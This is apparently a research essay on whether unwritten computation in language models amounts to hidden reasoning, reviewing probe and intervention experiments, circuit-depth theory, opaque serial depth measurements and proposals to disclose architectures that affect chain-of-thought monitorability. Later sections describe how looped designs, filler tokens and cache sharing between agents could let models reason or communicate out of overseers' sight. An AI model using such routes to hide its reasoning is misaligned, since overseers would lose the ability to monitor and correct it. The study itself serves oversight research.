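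Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the word "reasoning" even for the text that models do write, and propose "derivational trace" as a neutral name. They are concerned with whether the text leads to the solution in any logically interpretable way, not whether it resembles human thought. Their best evidence comes from transformers trained on mazes together with the working of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, so that a program could check every line the models wrote. Valid working was only loosely correlated with correct paths. Models trained on swapped traces, with each maze paired with the working for a different one, solved mazes as well as models trained on correct traces, or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces.

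They found something similar when they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions. Training on incorrect working paired with correct answers produced better results than training on correct working. The models may have been able to answer without any working, in which case its content had little chance to matter. The maze models also differ greatly from a large model that learned to write from human text. Kambhampati and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion, saying that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but perhaps by accident, and that users shouldn't rely on this correspondence. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) similarly concedes that the tokens can have an interpretable meaning but need not.

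Kambhampati and colleagues go too far when they deny that "aha" in the output of DeepSeek's R1 model could mark a sudden realization. They argue that the next forward pass differs from the previous one only by that one token. That is true of the text the model receives, but it doesn't settle what the hidden states contained when the model chose the word. They might have contained a signal that there was an error in the working, and later positions could read that signal through the cache.

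The swapped traces are also hard to reconcile with the view that the problem-solving happens only in the words. If a trace copied from the wrong maze does no harm, then the computation that finds the path through the right maze happens in the hidden states. The result undermines calling the text "reasoning" and supports residual computation.

### Does either kind count as inference?

Philosophers have debated what separates inference from one thought merely causing another. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives the example of a depressed person in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, but nobody would call this an inference. According to Boghossian, inference requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason. He calls this the Taking Condition.

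Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, restricts the subject to reasoning that is conscious, voluntary and done by a whole person, as when someone remembers last night's rain and concludes that the streets are wet. Unwritten computation in a language model doesn't meet this standard. Boghossian also excludes "machine inferences" by name, on the ground that people don't hold machines responsible for how well they reason.

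Written reasoning doesn't show that a model meets the Taking Condition either. Boghossian distinguishes an argument, a set of propositions with one marked as the conclusion, from an inference, a movement of thought. "Tungsten is 74. Carbon is 6. So the sum is 80." is an argument. Whether an inference produced it depends on the process behind it, just as it would if the model had replied only "80". When people say "so", it is a sign that they take one thing to support another. A model trained on human text would probably write "so" at that point whether or not it did. The Taking Condition therefore cannot justify calling the visible text reasoning but not the hidden computation.

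Many philosophers consider the condition too demanding even for people. Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, recommends dropping it, and Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that it cannot plausibly account for all the knowledge people gain by inference. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a test that doesn't require consciousness. They count a transition between thoughts as an inference if it follows a logical rule that depends on the thoughts' structure, not their subject matter.

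They cite an experiment in which people read a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. Seeing p made q easier to process, but seeing q instead had no such effect on p. If people had merely associated p with q, the effect should have appeared in both directions.

This test is much closer to one researchers could apply to a network. A model that adds whatever two atomic numbers it has retrieved, for any pair of elements, behaves as though it follows a rule that ignores subject matter, which is roughly what steps 4 and 5 require. However, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that thoughts have separable parts, like the words in a sentence, and it isn't obvious that a vector of 7,168 numbers has any. They also require the rules to be logical, and addition may not qualify.

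Despite their disagreements, neither Boghossian nor Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would call something reasoning just because it causes a conclusion, even when the cause is about the right subject. The depressive's thoughts would pass steps 1 and 2, which is a good reason not to speak of reasoning until there is evidence for the later steps.

### The case for and against the cautious term

"Hidden reasoning" suggests that the model could have written out its reasoning in sentences but didn't, and that someone hid it. "Residual computation" doesn't imply sentence-like thoughts, intentions or a motive for leaving things out, and it applies equally well to a lookup, a sum or a vague bias towards shorter answers.

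Critics can reply that "residual computation" describes every output, and so tells us nothing about a particular one. Every forward pass involves hidden states that affect the next token and that no reader could reconstruct by eye, even when a model answers "Hello" with "Hi". The usable-information definition makes the problem, if anything, worse. A single matrix multiplication turns the vector after the last layer into scores for every token, so a linear probe can always extract something about the next token from that vector.

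This objection is correct when applied to the bare statement that residual computation occurs. The term is useful only with a measurement attached. A researcher has to specify the reader, the quantity being predicted, the layer and positions, and the size of the effect compared with a sensible control. For example, a researcher might report that a linear probe identifies the first atomic number far more often from the text and the states at layer 40 than from the text alone, and that swapping in states from another question changes the sum to match that question in a third of cases. These results are invented, but either effect could have been zero, so the claim is no longer trivial.

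The term "residual" may also play down what it describes, because it suggests something left over after the main work is done, whereas almost all the arithmetic in a transformer goes unwritten. If a model does retrieve two numbers, add them and use the total to name a third element, then grouping this with the "Hello" and "Hi" example obscures the most interesting case. Wang, who thinks reasoning happens mainly in the internal process, would presumably agree.

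Calling the unwritten work "residual computation" doesn't rule out structured problem-solving. Evidence of intermediate values, dependence and generality would justify calling it "hidden reasoning". But calling it "merely" residual computation also requires experimental evidence if "merely" means that the hidden states contain no intermediate values, or that the model never builds on them.

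## What evidence would tell the two descriptions apart?

Residual computation and hidden reasoning both predict that changing the hidden states can change the answer, so this result alone cannot distinguish them. An experiment has to test a prediction that only one of the descriptions makes. Most ways of making a model "think more" are poorly suited to this because they change several things at once. For example, asking for a chain of thought adds meaningful text, alters the hidden states and increases the amount of computation. In a position paper, Wang tries to separate these three factors.

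### Text, latent states and compute

Wang distinguishes three factors, each the basis of a hypothesis about what drives multi-step reasoning. S is the meaning of the written reasoning. Z is the latent-state trajectory, the path of hidden states that carries the model's intermediate commitments, excluding hidden activity irrelevant to the task. B is generic serial compute, meaning extra computation for iterating, searching or sampling in any form.

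| Hypothesis | What does the main work | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| H1, latent | Hidden states, which the text reports only in part | Changing the states alters the reasoning even when the text is missing or unfaithful. Commitments often form before the words. |
| H2, surface | The written steps | Changing the text has the strongest effect. Commitments follow the text closely. |
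| H0, compute | Extra computation of any kind | Equal amounts of compute bring similar gains, with or without meaningful text. |

Wang proposes testing the two descriptions under six conditions. For the tungsten question, these could be a direct answer, a written line that gives the two atomic numbers, an equally long line with no useful content, a targeted change to the hidden states, a sham change of the same size, and extra compute alone, such as a vote over several attempts. The line with no useful content controls for the additional tokens, and the sham change controls for general disturbance. Researchers should also measure when the model settles on an answer and say in advance which result would count against their preferred hypothesis.

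### Experiments on a matched budget

Wang ran a version of this comparison on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, charging every method to the same account:

budget = sum of (weight × count) over generated tokens, cache steps, interventions on hidden states, verifier calls, tool calls and search branches.

A family of methods represents each hypothesis. The surface family includes free-form chains of thought and checked scratchpads, the latent family includes several ways of steering hidden states, and the compute family includes majority voting and shallow tree search. At each budget, Wang chose the method from each family that did best on validation problems and ran it once on the test problems. The table gives the best-scoring family's lead over the runner-up at the same budget, in percentage points.

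| Kind of task | Winning family | Lead on generated problems | Lead on a standard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: only the answer matters | Latent | 2.4 | 1.9 (GSM8K-Platinum, school mathematics) |
| The solution depends on a visible plan or trace | Surface | 2.1 | 2.3 (HotpotQA, questions across several documents) |
| Search matters most | Compute | 3.2 | 3.4 (500 problems from MATH, competition mathematics) |
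| Mixed | None | 0.5 | 0.6 (HumanEval+, programming) |

In the generated problems, unlike the benchmarks, the type of problem cannot explain why the winner changes, because Wang wrote the same four types (arithmetic, graphs, planning and code) in all four versions.

For ordinary tasks, Wang also identified a candidate latent state and intervened on it. On GSM8K-Platinum, removing the state lowered the score by 8.6 points more than a sham removal, and copying a correct version into failing runs recovered 6.3 points more than a random copy. Removing the state while preserving the text did 4.9 points more harm than corrupting the text while preserving the state. On HotpotQA, where the visible plan controls what the model retrieves, corrupting the text did more harm, by 1.9 points.

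The leads are small, and Wang reports them without error bars. A score near 58% on 500 problems has a margin of error of about four points either way, which is larger than the 3.4-point lead. Averaging over three models and comparing methods on the same problems would narrow the margin, but by an unknown amount. The surface family's win is also partly due to the task design, since Wang made the visible trace necessary for success in those tasks.

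Matching compute is also hard. Ten separate attempts at a question can use as much compute as one chain ten times as long, but only the long chain lets a late step build on an early one. The compute count adds up operations without recording which depend on which, even though B is supposed to be *serial* compute. The winning budgets are also only 1.25 to 2.25 times the compute of a direct answer, which would normally leave little room for a written chain. Yet Qwen3-8B scored 88.1% on GSM8K-Platinum at the low end of that range. This is high for a model of its size that writes no steps, so probably either the "direct" baseline already includes some written working or the count assigns little compute to such working.

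Comparing the effects of text and hidden states raises a deeper problem, because text in a transformer can influence later tokens only through hidden states. Suppose a model writes "Tungsten is 74", and an experimenter changes the text to 79 but forces the later states to keep the values they had before the edit. The model will still answer 80. The latent hypothesis predicts this, but so does the view that the model had to write 74 in order to find it. Wang's evidence that the candidate state already predicts the outcome at the end of the prompt partly addresses this objection.

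### Why a latent default, and what would overturn it

Wang favours the latent hypothesis (H1) because it accounts for more of the literature than its rivals. If reasoning happened mainly in the text, it would be odd for written reasoning to be unfaithful so often. If the gains came mainly from extra compute, it would be hard to explain why particular hidden states predict the answer, or why steering them changes it. But Wang offers H1 only as a default for ordinary tasks. Compute-matched experiments would weaken or overturn it if they repeatedly showed either that changes to the text had more effect than matched changes to the hidden states, or that extra compute alone recovered the gains now credited to those states.

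Much of the support for H1 is indirect, as Wang acknowledges. In an appendix that grades representative studies, Wang rates none of the evidence above medium. That evidence includes probes that read an answer early, models trained to pass vectors between steps, and experiments that steer hidden features. Other work has raised doubts about each.

Even if a probe can read an answer early, the model may not have decided on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined the moment just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in its written reasoning. A probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, compared with 23% by guessing. A probe of the same type identified the eventual answer only 22% of the time, compared with 19% by guessing. Probes can therefore pick up the next thing a model will write. With Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the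 final answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate, but the two settings differed in too many ways to say why.

Coconut is the best-known latent-CoT model, and Wang cites its success on puzzles that reward searching several paths at once. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained Coconut from GPT-2, along with a control that had the same training curriculum but did not feed vectors back. The control showed the same apparent search pattern. Removing Coconut's latent steps lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8% on the puzzles and from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. The vectors therefore mattered for arithmetic but were dispensable on the puzzles, where they had looked most like search. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent steps are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

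More latent steps don't necessarily help either. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% as the number of steps rose from 6 to 21. This counts against both the compute hypothesis and the idea that each added vector contributes a step of reasoning.

The steering evidence has a different weakness, which is that steering may change S along with Z. Wang cites a study in which steering a few features improved accuracy without a prompt to reason step by step. The study's current title, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that steering can trigger written reasoning. Features that look like reasoning may also be responding to vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted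 a few words associated with such features into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidate "reasoning features" became active, depending on the model and dataset.

### A latent mediator need not be reasoning

Even if further experiments confirmed H1, they would not settle whether "reasoning" is the right word. Wang asks what the primary object of reasoning is, which assumes that reasoning is going on. A candidate state could also pass the tests without holding an intermediate value.

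A state that means only "expect a two-digit number" could pass all of Wang's tests. It would predict success early, removing it would hurt performance, and restoring it would rescue some failed runs. Passing these tests is therefore evidence that a state affects the answer and carries some information, but not that it holds intermediate values or that those values depend on one another.

H0 also differs from residual computation. A model could rely on one specific hidden state, contrary to H0, without taking any unwritten steps. Residual computation is compatible with all three hypotheses, including H2, which accepts that hidden states are needed to produce the text. Telling the two descriptions apart therefore requires tests aimed at particular intermediate values. The tungsten examples below illustrate predictions for such tests and are not reported results.

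### Changing the text, or emptying it

One test is to edit a written step. Boman suggests comparing the model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of trace: its own, a correct one supplied by the experimenter, a minimally corrupted one, and an irrelevant one of the same length. For the tungsten question, the corrupted trace might read "Tungsten is 79. Carbon is 6." If the model answers 85, it took the addend from the text. If it answers 80, it ignored the text, but the test reveals little about how it got 80.

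A test that corrupts the chain of thought should use a trace that stops before the sum, because corrupting the line that contains the answer mostly measures whether the model copies it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes prompts with correct working followed by a wrong final answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters, from five families, followed the wrong answer almost every time, though much larger models did so far less often.

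Supplied text is also unlike what the model would have written. In a pilot for *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026; a different Wang) checked 335 long rewrites, and the model under test rejected the opening token of every one. So they also compared short and long solutions that a model had written itself, using the same plan. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions were 0.5 points less accurate on competition mathematics, which is practically no difference. In a separate experiment, they padded short traces with fluent but irrelevant prose. Real reasoning of about the same length scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded version in all six models.

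These results count against the idea that length alone helps. But the padding was added to a trace that already contained the steps, so the experiment did not test whether a model can work out missing steps while processing meaningless text. Testing that would require replacing the whole trace with filler tokens. If "Tungsten is 74. Carbon is 6." gives no better results than an equal number of dots, the written values weren't needed. If the dots improved the model's answers, we still wouldn't know whether they helped it find 74 and 6 or helped in some more general way.

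A dot takes about as much computation to process as a written "74", but it carries no result back to the first layer. A string of dots therefore gives the model less opportunity to build on earlier results than a written chain of thought of the same length.

The comparison also needs a model that has stopped writing out its reasoning. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling one reasoning model not to reason did not reliably stop it, because its output format automatically opened a section for written thinking. The experimenters had to insert a sentence saying that the thinking was finished and close the section themselves.

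### Readable is not the same as used

Researchers can hold the text fixed and examine or change the hidden states. Information is decodable if a probe or similar tool can read it from the states, and it is used if the model's output depends on it, but neither property implies the other.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that a probe can find the right value at a token where the model no longer needs it. Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country containing a given city, without writing the country. At the last token of the question, the country was almost perfectly readable from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the entire hidden state there, at any layer tested up to layer 20, did not change the answer. At the city's own token, replacing only the part of the state that represented the country with another country's produced that other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

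A model can also give a wrong answer while its activations encode the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe identified the correct value in 74% of the cases where the model had answered incorrectly, compared with about 2% by guessing.

Removing information from a model tests more directly whether the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the hidden states into simpler features, then compared the features that the probe weighted heavily with those to which the model's true-or-false answer was sensitive. Only about 12% were on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features. On statements not used to select the features, removing the shared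 features flipped 12% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones, so the gap between shared and probe-only features remained but was much smaller.

Failure to decode a value is weak evidence that it is absent. In four models, Merin compared questions that differed in a single digit and found clear traces of that digit at the end of the question. A standard probe, which has to work on one question at a time, identified the digit at most 52% of the time, even after training on 45,000 questions.

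The opposite danger in the tungsten example is that a probe trained on all 118 elements could itself learn to turn the word "tungsten" into 74, from states that contain only the word. Testing the probe on elements left out of its training would expose this. But even success on that test would show only that 74 is present in the states.

### Replacing one addend

A more demanding test is to replace a single intermediate value and check whether the answer changes by the right amount. In the tungsten question, researchers could replace the state that represents 74 with the state for 79, the atomic number of gold. If the model computes its answer from the two values, it should now reply 79 + 6 = 85, and similar swaps with rhenium (75) and osmium (76) should give 81 and 82. If the benefit comes from a general boost, such as having extra positions to process, the swap to gold should not make 85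 more likely than any other number.

If the 79 comes from a question about gold plus carbon, the transplant might also carry that question's finished answer, 85. Gold plus hydrogen is a better donor because 79 + 1 is 80, the same as 74 + 6, so a reply of 85 could not have been copied from either question. Brauer and colleagues used pairs that differ in only one addend, and Merin used pairs with equal answers.

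An experimenter can still mistake an input for an intermediate value. The state at "gold" contains the word as well as any number the model has retrieved. If the transplant carries the word across, later layers could retrieve 79 from it, and the experiment would differ little from typing "gold" into the question.

Merin encountered this problem with two-step sums of single digits. Replacing the whole state at the end of the first sum produced the predicted answer in 87% of pairs. But the token there was itself one of the digits being added, and replacing only the part of the state that encoded that digit produced the predicted answer in 88%. Replacing the part that represented the result of the first sum, with the copied digit removed, did so in only 4%. Without the separate test for copying, the 87% would have looked like strong evidence of an unwritten intermediate value.

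A failed transplant is also hard to interpret. The experimenter may have replaced 74 after the model had computed 80, or the model may have had another copy of 74 at a different position. Replacing the value at several layers and positions makes a null result more informative. The experimenter also needs to make random changes of the same size to control for general damage.

### Lengthening the chain

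A real procedure should extend to problems with more steps. Asking for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten, carbon and iron (26) adds a step and gives 106, but the model can look up all three numbers at once. Asking which element has the sum of tungsten and carbon as its atomic number, as in the earlier mercury example, makes the final lookup depend on the sum. In that version, swapping 74 for 79 should change the answer from mercury to astatine (element 85), which would be hard to attribute to a general boost.

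Accuracy alone is less informative here, because each additional fact is another chance to fail, whatever the mechanism. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it will get two steps right 81% of the time and four steps right 66% of the time. A sudden collapse in accuracy could equally mean that the model had memorized only familiar combinations or that it ran out of layers while carrying out a genuine procedure.

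### The tests compared

The transplant and the longer chain are most useful together, because the transplant tests whether a value feeds into the answer and the longer chain tests whether the same procedure works on more than one type of question.

| Test | Result favouring hidden reasoning | Result favouring only residual computation | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a written step, with length and compute matched | The model still answers 80, and separate tests show that it used an unwritten 74 and 6. | The answer follows the edited text to 85, so the model took the intermediate value from the text. | The model may copy a written final answer, or react to text it would not have produced. |
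| Keep the text and change the hidden states | Changes to specific intermediate values have specific effects on the answer. | Many different changes raise or lower accuracy in a similar way. | A readable value may be unused, and a large change may simply damage the model. |
| Replace the text with filler of equal length | Filler helps, and the states there hold question-specific values that the answer depends on. | Filler helps even when its states contain nothing about the question. | Extra tokens also change positions and attention, and equal cost doesn't mean equal serial depth. |
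| Replace 74 with 79 | The answer becomes 85, even when neither original question has that answer. | The answer stays at 80 or changes to no number in particular. | The transplant may carry the word "gold" or a finished answer, or miss another copy of 74. |
| Add dependent steps | The model handles new combinations, and a swapped value carries through to the later steps. | Success is limited to familiar combinations or one fixed length. | Longer questions are harder for any mechanism, and a real procedure can run out of layers. |

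## How many steps can a model take without writing anything down?

A transformer does billions of operations in one forward pass, but its number of layers limits how many it can do one after another. Extra tokens hardly raise that limit unless they carry results back to the first layer.

### Serial and parallel work

One person adding 1,024 numbers has to do 1,023 additions, one after another. A team of 512 people can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. More people wouldn't speed this up, because each addition combines only two numbers. Computer scientists call the number of rounds the depth of a computation, and the amount of work done at the same time its width.

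A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all positions at once but needs the output of the layer below. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* compares transformers to many machines that work in parallel and exchange messages in rounds. If the machines can solve a problem in R rounds, a transformer can solve it with a number of layers proportional to R. The machines can also simulate an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L.

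A solution that takes many steps on paper doesn't always need much depth. Suppose a table pairs every number with another number, and we want to know where 1,024 successive lookups lead. Doing them one at a time takes 1,024 rounds. But a team working on every entry in parallel could find where two lookups lead in the first round, combine those results to get four in the second, and reach 1,024 in the tenth. Transformers can use this kind of shortcut on some problems. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that repeating a model's middle layers about log n times, for an input of n tokens, is enough to decide whether a route connects two points in a network.

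Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. If widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve this problem in general, although an ordinary step-by-step program can solve it in reasonable time.

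### What a fixed number of layers can solve

A circuit here is a network of simple gates without loops. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant and whose number of gates grows only polynomially as the input grows. The gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. This large class includes sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve any problem outside TC⁰.

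*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that such transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if enough blank padding tokens are added to the input. The construction turns a problem into a logical formula with k variables, each of which can stand for any position in the input. Every combination of positions gets its own padding token. The layers then evaluate the formula from the inside out, one level of nesting per layer.

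In Pfau and colleagues' puzzle, a model must decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero modulo 10. A list of 20 entries gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, so 8,000 padding tokens are enough to check them all at once. A list of 40 would need 64,000 tokens but no more layers. Padding lets the model do more computation in parallel, but no amount of it lets a fixed-depth transformer solve problems outside TC⁰.

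That conclusion doesn't depend much on the details of the model. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) varied the attention type, vector width and numerical precision. They found that once a vector has enough bits to tell the input positions apart, only precision and depth matter. If precision stays constant as inputs get longer, padded transformers can solve only problems in a weaker class, AC⁰, whose circuits can't compute a majority vote.

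Written tokens extend what a transformer can solve because each one starts a new pass from the first layer. With a chain of thought, a model can solve sequential problems outside TC⁰, if standard conjectures hold. Running the same layers repeatedly also helps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that padded transformers that loop about (log n)ᵈ times solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the corresponding class of deeper circuits. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as adding workspace and recurrence as adding sequential depth. Looping and chain of thought have different strengths. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* finds that unwritten iteration allows efficient parallel computation, while the random choice of written tokens makes approximate counting possible.

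All these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed or grows slowly, and some use simplified attention. They establish that a limit exists, but we can't use them to determine whether a 61-layer model reading a twenty-token question can take five dependent steps or fifty.

### Measuring the longest unwritten path

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a measure that gives a number for a particular model. They first define the depth of a network. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. Each gate counts as one unit. If f is the function that the network computes, then

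depth(f) = the smallest value, over all permitted circuits for f, of the longest path from input to output.

A permitted circuit can't be vastly larger than the network. Otherwise, a huge table of precomputed answers would make almost any computation look shallow.

Next, someone has to mark the points in the computation that people can interpret, such as the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between these marked points. A model that writes for an hour may do a lot of serial work, but its opaque serial depth is only the depth of its deepest forward pass.

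Finding the shallowest circuit is infeasible in practice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute an upper bound on its depth from the network's own operations. Their algorithm starts at each interpretable point and traces the computation backwards until it reaches another interpretable point. At every operation, it adds that operation's depth to the greatest depth among its inputs. For example, adding n numbers in pairs has depth log₂ n, rounded up.

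They demonstrate the method on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights (1) and applies a simple function called a ReLU (1), for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3.

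The total depth is 9. Doubling both hidden layers to eight neurons would raise the number of multiplications from 24 to 80, but the depth only from 9 to 11, because each of the two sums would add one unit.

The same calculation works for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound by hand | Bound at full context | Automatic calculator |
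|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Suppose a 300-token prompt for the 27B model is followed by 300 dots. The bound rises from 11,322 + 20 log₂ 300, or about 11,487, to 11,322 + 20 log₂ 600, or about 11,507. Doubling the context adds 20 units, less than 0.2%, because ten layers attend to the whole context and each has two sums over positions that become one level deeper. The other 52 layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the formula assumes that their window is already full. If it used the actual text length for those layers too, the increase would be 124 units, still only about 1%.

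The dots roughly double the number of positions at which the model can work, so they add a lot of width. If the model instead wrote 300 meaningful tokens, each depending on the last, the computation could contain a path more than three million units long. Almost none of that path would count as opaque, because it would pass through a written token about every 11,500 units.

### What the units mean

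The bound of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B counts elementary operations, not the reasoning steps the model can take without writing anything down. Each layer uses about 188 of these operations, mostly for the sums inside matrix multiplications. Retrieving one atomic number could easily take several layers, and therefore many hundreds of operations.

The bounds also depend on how efficiently the circuit is arranged. The automatic calculator gives results about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some simplifications. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, recalculated the bound for Gemma 3 1B with slightly more flexible gates, merging operations and running more of them in parallel, it fell from 4,490 to 1,954.

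Comparisons between different designs therefore need care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had 28 layers instead of 48 and a much shorter context. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, compared with 13,750 for a larger Gemma 4 model. Since both figures are upper bounds, part of the gap may come from how the calculator handles the code.

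Some operations add depth but could hardly support any thinking. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalization procedure adds 12,200 units of depth across the 61 layers, though each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Redwood Research considers the resulting high score a flaw in its own definition.

A much larger uncertainty is which points count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma writes a block of text by starting with random tokens and repeatedly revising the whole block. Between revisions it passes on both the current tokens and a set of vectors. Engels and colleagues calculated a bound of 608,016 if the state between revisions is not interpretable, 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If it is interpretable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 bound.

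They have some evidence for the lower figure. Restricting each vector to information about its eight most likely tokens did not reduce performance on their benchmarks, so the model apparently doesn't need more information than that. The higher figure is also a worst case, based on 48 revisions instead of the usual 12 to 16. Redwood Research still classifies DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model and doubts that this sort of decoding will work as well on larger models. The disagreement is about what people can read, so calculating the figures more accurately won't resolve it.

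### Designs that lengthen the path

The limit on ordinary transformers depends on information from later layers returning to earlier ones only as a token. Some designs relax that rule.

| Design | What returns or continues unread | Effect on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Nothing returns to an earlier layer | Proportional to the number of layers, with a small addition for context length |
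| Looped transformer | Hidden states go through the same layers again | Multiplied by the number of loops |
| Simple recurrent network | A hidden state passes from token to token | Grows with layers plus tokens |
| Continuous thoughts, as in Coconut | The final vector re-enters the first layer | Multiplied by the number of thoughts |
| Unreadable long-term memory | Stored vectors that later runs read and rewrite | No limit based on the model's size or context |

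With 1,000 continuous thoughts, a model the size of Gemma 3 27B would have a bound of more than 11 million units. The bound does not show whether trained models use this capacity.

Recurrence doesn't always make a model this deep. Mamba, a recurrent design, normally passes a hidden state along the text, but a mathematically equivalent procedure can run largely in parallel. Depth is a property of the function, not of how the software runs it, so Redwood Research counts Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

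When loops share cache entries, a model's chain of unwritten steps can keep growing from one token to the next. For example, a looped model might make ten passes per token but save memory by keeping only five cache slots, so that pass six overwrites the entries from pass one. At the next token, pass one reads what pass six stored. The model can build on that result through pass six and store a further result for the following token. The unwritten chain then grows with the length of the text, even though no token gets more than ten passes. Such a model could carry out a long chain of dependent steps while writing only a row of dots.

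*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Redwood Research's calculations, proposes rules for which points count as readable. A model's tokens qualify if pre-training taught it to produce human-understandable material there, nobody has since added outputs without such meanings, and nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Anyone who knows the model's design and training plan can apply these rules before training starts.

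The drawback is that the rules don't take into account what the text looks like, so a chain of thought that degenerates into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as readable. The rules also exclude "token superpositions", in which a model receives a weighted blend of several token vectors instead of one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count those as interpretable, since the blend is still made of tokens.

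By this measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 units. Redwood Research finds that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would double only every three or four years. Looping a model's layers twice would double it immediately.

### Astra and the case for disclosure

This became a practical dispute in September 2026. Fortune (2026) described reports that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth, and the company's reply that it had limited the technique. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation graph was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed out that reusing layers adds hidden computation,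 as adding ordinary layers does, and doesn't by itself suppress the visible chain of thought.

Raschka is right that a loop is not special in itself, but the comparison with GPT-4 leaves considerable uncertainty. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. A single depth figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes paths that run through the cache from one token to the next.

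Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish externally verified depth figures for all their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Evaluators wouldn't necessarily have to see the designs, since interviews and a whistleblower channel might be enough. Companies would also let outsiders review their evidence on how well people can monitor the models, and publish a policy on designs that allow more unwritten reasoning.

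AI agents that exchange parts of their caches could communicate in a form that nobody can read while adding very little depth. Depth figures would miss this communication, which the proposal is meant to catch, so Redwood Research wants companies to disclose cache sharing separately.

### Short chains and wide searches

The depth limit rules out one strong version of the hidden-reasoning claim, that a standard transformer can carry on a long private train of thought over a row of dots, with each dot continuing from the last. Each step that depends on an earlier one has to happen in a higher layer, so the model runs out of layers after a few steps, however many dots there are. A longer chain has to pass some of its results through tokens that the model chooses, though the limit doesn't require those tokens to mean what they appear to mean.

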